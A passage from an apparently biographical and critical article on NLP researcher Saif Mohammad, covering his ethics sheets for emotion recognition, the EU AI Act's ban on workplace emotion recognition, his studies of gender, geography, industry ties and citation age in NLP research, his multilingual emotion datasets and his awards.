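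Anyone may write an ethics sheet. Researchers who already work on a task know its details, but Mohammad warned that experience also creates blind spots and that newcomers from psychology or linguistics may notice what others miss. He wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, though a small team could start without them. He also wanted several competing sheets for each task, because a single official sheet would leave no room for dissent and large committees tend to keep only what nobody objects to.

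In an appendix he answered several objections:

- *Only controversial tasks need a sheet.* Mohammad wanted one for every task that significantly affects people. If the risk is minimal, the sheet can be short, but nobody knows that the risk is minimal until someone has looked.
- *Nobody can foresee the harms.* He agreed that nobody can foresee all of them, but thought that researchers had not tried hard enough. Authors should revise their sheets as they learn more.
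- *Ethics is a matter for the companies that deploy systems.* Companies build on academic research, he replied, so academics should explain what they have made.
- *Sheets will slow research down.* He expected them to save time for anyone who wants to work responsibly, and thought that some slowing down would be good anyway.

The third answer is the weakest. Mohammad added that academics are often free of conflicts of interest, since they will not lose their jobs for raising concerns. Yet earlier in the same paper he criticised datasheets and model cards because the people who write them want to get papers accepted and win over the community. A researcher who has spent a career on a task has much the same incentive when writing its ethics sheet. Having several sheets for a task would partly remedy this, provided that different people write them.

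### A sheet for emotion recognition

Mohammad's worked example was his own field. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in June 2022. Automatic emotion recognition is the use of software to infer emotion from text, voice, faces or other signals, and the sheet concentrates on text. Mohammad wrote it alone, after posting a draft online and asking for comments. He sorted the 50 considerations into five groups:

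| Group | Considerations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task design | 10 | An insurer could raise someone's premium because software inferred a mental illness from their posts. |
| Data | 13 | If annotators disagree about a text, keeping the majority's label erases how a minority reads it. |
| Method | 8 | Systems for detecting abuse have learned to flag any comment containing *gay*, *Muslim* or *Jew*. |
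| Impact and evaluation | 10 | People should be able to challenge a prediction, for example with a tool that shows which changes to the input would alter it. |
| Privacy and social groups | 9 | Police could use lie-detection software to get around a suspect's right not to incriminate themselves. |

Much of the sheet depends on a distinction between three things that a system might try to detect: what a person feels, what they are trying to convey, and what someone else thinks they feel. A miserable person may post a cheerful tweet, for example, which a reader takes as sarcasm. The usual sources of training data do not reveal what the person feels. Hashtags that writers add themselves, like those Mohammad used in 2013, show what they are trying to convey, while labels from paid annotators show what readers perceive. Mohammad concluded that systems "should not claim to determine one's emotional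 state" from words, faces or gait.

His own competition, SemEval-2018 Task 1, had blurred this distinction. Its instructions called for the score that best represented "the mental state of the tweeter". In the slides for a 2021 talk, also called *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks*, he described the same competition as inferring the state that the writer "is trying to convey". The second description fits the criticism in his sheet much better, but even that is generous, because people other than the writers had labelled the tweets.

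The choice of theory also determines which emotions a system looks for. In the 1960s the psychologist Paul Ekman popularised the theory that a few basic emotions, such as joy, fear and sadness, are universal and produce similar facial expressions everywhere. Developers like this theory because it gives them a short list of labels and a direct way to infer feelings from facial expressions. Mohammad cited a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who found that facial expressions are an unreliable guide to emotion. He described the theory's standing inconsistently, writing in one place that many of its tenets "stand discredited or are in question" and in another that many "stand debunked".

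Mohammad thought researchers could keep using categories such as joy and anger, because people use them to talk about their feelings, but should not call them "basic" unless they accept basic-emotion theory. This argument also supports continued use of the NRC Emotion Lexicon, whose eight emotions come from Plutchik, another basic-emotion theorist. Mohammad was less critical of the rival approach behind his VAD lexicon, and described valence, arousal and dominance as "largely independent", which the later Vermont study disputed.

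Careless use of the theory can lead to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging a person's character or inner state from their appearance. Researchers have published systems that they claim can detect criminality or trustworthiness from a face. Mohammad warned that high accuracy on a test set does not confirm such claims, because it can result from a quirk of the data. If all the photographs of criminals came from police files, for example, a program could learn to recognise police photographs.

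Mohammad, who himself works with text, considered language better evidence of emotion than faces, citing a long tradition of treating it as a window into the mind. That seems reasonable, since people can say how they feel. But he also acknowledged that there is no evidence that language reveals even a substantial part of someone's emotional state.

The risks are greatest when a system is used to judge individuals. It usually has little information about the person, so it relies on patterns from other people and is most likely to misjudge those who express themselves unusually, including some autistic people. More information about the person would help, but collecting it means more surveillance. Mohammad asked developers to find a balance for each use and to obtain meaningful consent, but he did not offer a general solution. He called continuous mass collection of emotional data without consent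 "dangerous to society".

Studying large groups avoids some of these errors, which is also why he recommends it for lexicons. But it creates a problem of group privacy, because a company that cannot identify individuals can still work out when a certain type of customer is sad and therefore more likely to buy.

Mohammad still does not reject emotion recognition. He opens the sheet by asking whether anyone should build such systems, and declines to give a general answer. He answers "No" to the question of whether machines can ever infer a person's true emotional state. But he thinks they can infer some small part of it well enough to be useful, and that machines which deal with people need some of this ability to avoid being offensive. He objects to specific uses, such as screening airport passengers by their faces or finding dissidents, but accepts others, such as helping patients and their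 doctors track moods over time. His firmest rule is that nobody should use emotion recognition for fully automated decisions.

He has also kept building tools for the field, and his website lists new emotion lexicons and datasets up to 2026 and a 2025 competition on emotion detection. Someone who thinks the whole field is unsound will find the sheet too lenient, because almost all of its 57 closing recommendations are about how to do the work well. He does not rank them, so a developer can follow the easy ones and still claim to have used the sheet. Mohammad anticipated this and included "ethics washing", attending to ethics for appearances, among his 50 considerations.

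### Uptake and the law

At least one outsider, an engineer at the software company Cloudera, took up the proposal. The engineer wrote an ethics sheet for AI-assisted comic book art, crediting Mohammad's paper as the inspiration, to accompany a blog post proposing the task, which was the timing Mohammad had asked for. It raised real problems, including lost work for artists and training images that companies had collected without consent. The sheet is candid and useful, but it also shows how easily people writing one can end up reviewing their own idea. The engineer was writing for an employer, openly favoured the technology, and admitted to consulting only colleagues, not artists or ethicists.

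The field's institutions put more weight on documents for single papers. In 2022 the organisers of NAACL, the ACL's North American conference, announced in *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* that a checklist on ethics and reproducibility was now part of the submission form for ACL Rolling Review, the society's shared peer-review system. Every author who submits there encounters the checklist, whereas nobody has to read or write an ethics sheet. A checklist can still attract boilerplate answers, and authors encounter it when they have finished the work, which was Mohammad's original complaint. He has since worked on documents for single papers too, as a co-author of AI Usage Cards.

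Neither document can stop a company from selling a harmful product. Since 2 February 2025, however, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the preamble, the lawmakers give reasons similar to Mohammad's, citing the limited reliability of such systems and the way emotional expression varies across cultures, situations and even within one person.

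The ban is stricter than his advice where it applies. He would let software assist a human decision-maker, but an employer cannot make a banned system legal by leaving the final decision to a manager. The ban is also narrower than his advice because it does not cover airport screening or insurance pricing, two of his examples of misuse, although the Act regulates some such uses in other ways.

The biggest difference concerns text. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as face or voice. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices apply this definition to the ban, which therefore covers software that infers emotion from the rhythm of someone's typing but not from the words they type. An employer could run sentiment analysis on staff emails without breaking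 this rule, though data protection law would still apply. Mohammad's objections to judging individuals apply to those emails as much as to faces, because the software would have little information about each writer and employees may have no real chance to refuse.

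## Studies of NLP research, multilingual datasets and recognition, 2019–2026

While Mohammad was testing language software for bias, he began to study the researchers who build it. In 2019 he combined the ACL Anthology, a free online archive of NLP papers, with citation counts from Google Scholar. He called the project NLP Scholar.

### NLP Scholar and the gender gap

In *The State of NLP Literature* (2019), Mohammad counted 44,896 papers in the ACL Anthology, the earliest from 1965. Nearly 12,000 people had published at least one in 2017 or 2018. Google Scholar doesn't allow bulk downloads of its data, so he took citation counts from the public profiles of authors with at least three papers in the Anthology. These profiles covered about 74% of the papers, according to *NLP Scholar* (2020), which presents a tool for searching the data. The project's citation figures therefore probably underrepresent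 newcomers and visitors from other fields.

The Anthology does not record authors' gender. *Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research* (Mohammad, 2020) estimates it, starting with a list of 11,932 authors and their genders that Adam Vogel and Dan Jurafsky published in 2012. Mohammad added authors whose first name belongs to one gender at least 95% of the time, either among babies born in the United States or among authors of biomedical papers. This covered 76% of the 37,733 authors, and he excluded the rest. When the name lists and Vogel and Jurafsky's list both gave a gender for the same person, they agreed more than 98% of the time. The check is not fully independent, because Vogel and Jurafsky had also used lists of baby names.

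Mohammad estimated that women made up 29.7% of authors, 29.2% of first authors and 25.5% of last authors. The first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the most senior. The share of women had not grown since 2006.

He then compared citations for 26,949 papers published up to 2016. Papers with a woman as first author averaged 37.6 citations, compared with 50.4 for those with a man. The medians were much closer, at 11 and 13, so a few very highly cited papers by men account for much of the difference in averages.

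Men's papers averaged more citations than women's at every level of experience Mohammad examined, and in 54 of 66 research areas. He concluded that the gap was unlikely to be due to women being newer to the field or working on less popular topics. However, he tested these factors separately, so his analysis doesn't show how much of the gap would remain after allowing for both. The gap had narrowed considerably since the 1990s.

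In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) object to using names in this way at all. They argue that nobody can know how often such a method is wrong without asking the people concerned. It misgenders some transgender people and leaves out non-binary people. Excluding ambiguous names also changes who is in the study, and many Chinese names become ambiguous when written in the Roman alphabet. They credit Mohammad with acknowledging some of these problems, but criticise him for using names to measure both who the authors are and how other researchers perceive them.

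Mohammad had answered part of this in advance. He wrote that he was estimating totals, not the gender of any individual, and that self-reported data, which he considered more inclusive, is hard to get for old papers. He also pointed out that researchers often know the people they cite only by name, so the gender they infer from a name can influence whom they cite. This is a good defence of the citation analysis, but not of the authorship figures. The 29.7% is best read as an estimate for authors with clearly gendered names, because the share of women among the remaining quarter could be quite different.

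### Geography and industry

Mohammad next studied geographic differences in NLP research with Diyi Yang of Stanford University and two researchers at Georgia Tech. Their paper, *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh et al., 2022), used authors' affiliations to assign papers to countries. North America and Western Europe produced 65% of the papers, while Africa, South America and South-East Asia together produced 3.7%.

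Citation counts also differed widely among the ten countries that publish the most. In all 13 conferences, journals and other venues the team compared, the typical paper from the United States had more citations than the venue's median, and the typical paper from China or India had fewer. This comparison mixes old and new papers, which probably puts China at a disadvantage because it started publishing heavily only recently. But papers of the same age also showed a gap. One or two years after publication, the most and least cited of the ten countries differed by an average of about 3.5 citations per paper, and after 15 years by about 23.

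More encouragingly, each of the ten countries came to divide its citations more evenly among the ten, on average. The average Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a perfectly even split, fell from 0.60 in 2000 to 0.39 in 2021. The program found no country for about a fifth of the papers, and the study did not investigate the causes of the differences.

Mohammad also worked with Mohamed Abdalla, Jan Philip Wahle and others on *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of the role of large technology companies in NLP research. They searched 78,187 papers for authors employed by any of the 100 largest technology companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The share of papers with at least one such author rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022.

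To find industry ties other than employment, the team also looked up the CVs and web pages of 681 people who had published at the ACL's 2022 conference. Among faculty members with information online, 66% had received money from industry, such as grants or research awards. The figure was 72% in the United States and 38% in Europe. Among students, 74% had won a company scholarship or worked as a company intern.

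The 14% is probably an underestimate because the list of companies left out private ones such as OpenAI. The funding figures are less certain, since they come from a single conference and people with industry ties may be more or less likely to publish a CV. The study measured how common these ties are, but did not test whether they change what researchers find. Abdalla and colleagues thought the ties common enough to justify a public database of financial relationships. They also called for publicly controlled computing infrastructure, possibly paid for by a tax on industry, so that companies would not monopolise the most expensive research.

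### Do NLP researchers forget older work?

Another set of studies dealt with the age of citations, meaning the number of years between the publication of a paper and that of the work it cites. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined about 71,500 NLP papers and found that 62% of their citations went to work from the previous five years. The share going to work at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% by 2021. The team, which again included Yang and Mohammad, attributed the drop mainly to the rapid growth in the number of papers and the arrival of neural networks.

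They also introduced a Citation Age Diversity index, which is meant to show how widely a group of papers draws on different periods:

CAD = 1 − G

Here G is the Gini coefficient of the papers' average citation ages, so the index measures how similar those averages are to one another. This does not match the team's description, in which 0 means citing work from just one year and 1 means citing evenly across past years. If every paper cited only work from the year before, all the averages would be 1, G would be 0, and the index would show maximum diversity. The share of citations to older work is better evidence, and it shows the same decline after 2014.

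Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, accepted that NLP papers cite newer work than before but disputed that this is a bias of the NLP community. They compared about 300,000 papers from 15 fields that researchers had posted on a popular preprint server. The average citation age, in years, fell in every branch of AI they examined and rose in several other fields:

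| Field | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| NLP | 10.90 | 6.15 |
| Computer vision | 9.54 | 5.93 |
| Machine learning | 10.91 | 7.61 |
| Artificial intelligence (general) | 17.61 | 7.24 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 12.95 | 14.23 |
| High-energy physics | 10.34 | 13.66 |

Nguyen and Eger concluded that researchers in fast-moving fields cite newer papers because knowledge there goes out of date quickly. The number of NLP papers in their collection grew about 32-fold in the same period, so researchers also had far more new work to cite.

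Mohammad, Wahle, Abdalla and two colleagues disagreed in a study they presented at the COLING conference in January 2025. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, sampled papers from 20 broad fields, plus NLP and machine learning, between 1980 and 2023. NLP had the lowest average citation age, 9.44 years, though medicine was practically level at 9.47. Linguistics averaged 11.61 and history 14.90. The share of citations to work more than ten years old had fallen by 12.8% from its peak in NLP, 5.5% in machine learning and 2.2% on average across the 20 fields. (The abstract gives the first two figures as declines in average citation age instead.)

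Wahle and colleagues saw this as the start of a wider trend that growth alone does not explain. To allow for growth, they divided the average citation age by a measure of the field's size:

adjusted age = average citation age / log(V + 1)

Here V is the number of papers. NLP's adjusted age still fell by 10.4%, but the denominator grows with the field, so the adjusted age would fall even if researchers kept citing papers of the same age. The adjustment therefore cannot rule out growth as the cause. A better test would compare the ages of the papers people cite with the ages of all the papers they could have cited.

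The two sides agree that the decline is steepest in AI. Whether it is harmful depends on how much of the neglected work was still useful, which none of these studies measured. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that measuring this would take expert judgment. They were right to worry that students may come to think they need not read anything more than a few years old.

Mohammad has studied other aspects of the field with Iryna Gurevych, his collaborator on the German experiments in his thesis. With two colleagues, they published work in 2023 on changes in the field's dominant methods and in 2025 on the kinds of contributions its papers make. He also helped design a form for disclosing the use of AI in research, presented in *AI Usage Cards* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023). Authors use it to report where AI helped with ideas, experiments, writing or code, whether a person checked the output,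 and who is responsible for it.

### Datasets for more languages

NLP Scholar had also shown that the field studies some languages far more than others. Mohammad searched paper titles for the names of 122 languages and found Chinese in 1,952, English in 1,339, French in 784, Amharic in 19 and Swahili in 8. English ranked second only because researchers who work on it often do not mention it.

Since then he has helped build datasets for languages that have few. The first large one was AfriSenti (2023), a collection of tweets in African languages for testing sentiment analysis. Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad led the work, and the 26 authors included Nedjma Ousidhoum, who has become one of Mohammad's most frequent collaborators. The team also ran a SemEval-2023 competition that Mohammad describes as the first NLP shared task on African languages.

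A year later Ousidhoum led SemRel2024, which covers 13 languages and deals with how closely sentences are related in meaning. Mohammad had studied the same question for words in his thesis. The accompanying competition on African and Asian languages drew 51 teams.

Muhammad, Ousidhoum, Mohammad and many others then built *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, mostly from Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America. Fluent speakers labelled texts from several domains, and a text could have more than one emotion label. The team tested how well systems identified the emotions in a text and judged their intensity. In cross-lingual tests, they also checked whether systems could identify emotions in one language using what they had learned from another.

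The researchers tested systems with and without large language models, and performance varied widely between languages and types of text. A system that recognises emotions well in one language may therefore do poorly in another. The labels record the emotions readers perceived rather than those the writers felt, a limitation Mohammad had discussed in his ethics sheet.

### Computational affective science

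Much of Mohammad's recent work belongs to what he calls computational affective science, which uses language and software to study emotion itself. For this work he made the lexicon WorryWords (2024), which records how strongly people associate 44,450 English words with anxiety. Another lexicon, Words of Warmth (2025), rates more than 26,000 words for their association with trust and sociability, two parts of how warm people judge others to be. With Wahle, Krishnapriya Vishnubhotla and Bela Gipp, he assembled a set of text features called ABCDE, short for affect, body, cognition, demographics and emotion.

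Other projects study emotion dynamics, psychologists' term for how a person's feelings change over time, such as how widely they swing and how quickly they settle. A program can look for similar patterns in text by scoring someone's posts in chronological order with an emotion lexicon. In 2023 Mohammad, Daniela Teodorescu, Tiffany Cheng and Alona Fyshe published a paper on these measures as markers of mental health. The following year he and another team examined emotion granularity, or how finely a person distinguishes between similar feelings.

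The second team's title calls emotion granularity in text an "aggregate-level indicator" of mental health. This fits Mohammad's usual advice to study groups rather than individuals, since even a reliable average difference between posts by people with and without a diagnosis would not show whether a particular person is ill.

Emotion dynamics can also be studied in fiction, where privacy is less of a concern. Mohammad again worked with Hirst, his doctoral adviser, on this research, along with Vishnubhotla and Adam Hammond. In 2022 they presented a collection of novels for studying how characters speak to and about one another, and in 2024 they published a study of emotion dynamics in literary novels.

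In May 2026, Mohammad and five colleagues held the first Workshop on Computational Affective Science in Palma de Mallorca, Spain. Its papers included the one on ABCDE and two he wrote with Teodorescu and others on how people of different ages express and regulate emotion on social media.

### Service and honours

The table lists Mohammad's main professional roles and awards, according to Mohammad's website and the curriculum vitae that Mohammad posted in May 2024.

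| Year | Role or award | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2025 | Shared task organiser | SemEval tasks in 2012, 2015, 2016, 2018, 2023, 2024 and 2025 |
| 2017–2019 | Co-chair, SemEval | About 1,000 participants a year |
| 2020 | Workshops chair, ACL conference | |
| From 2020 | Journal editor | *Computational Linguistics*; later also *Transactions of the ACL* and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* |
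| From 2021 | Editor, ACL Rolling Review | Senior action editor from 2022 |
| 2022 | Research Excellence Award | National Research Council Canada |
| 2023 | Best paper, AfricaNLP workshop | AfriSenti |
| 2023 | Honourable mention for best paper, ACL conference | *Forgotten Knowledge* |
| 2025 | Best resource paper, ACL conference | *BRIGHTER* |
| 2025 | Best shared task, SemEval | Emotion detection, with the *BRIGHTER* team |
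| 2025 | ACL Fellow | |
| 2026 | Programme chair, \*SEM | A conference on meaning in language; with Ousidhoum |

He shares the paper and shared-task awards with his co-authors. In May 2024 his h-index was 60, meaning that 60 of his publications had at least 60 citations each. The ACL made him a fellow for his contributions to "computational affective science, emotion detection and sentiment analysis, and responsible NLP".
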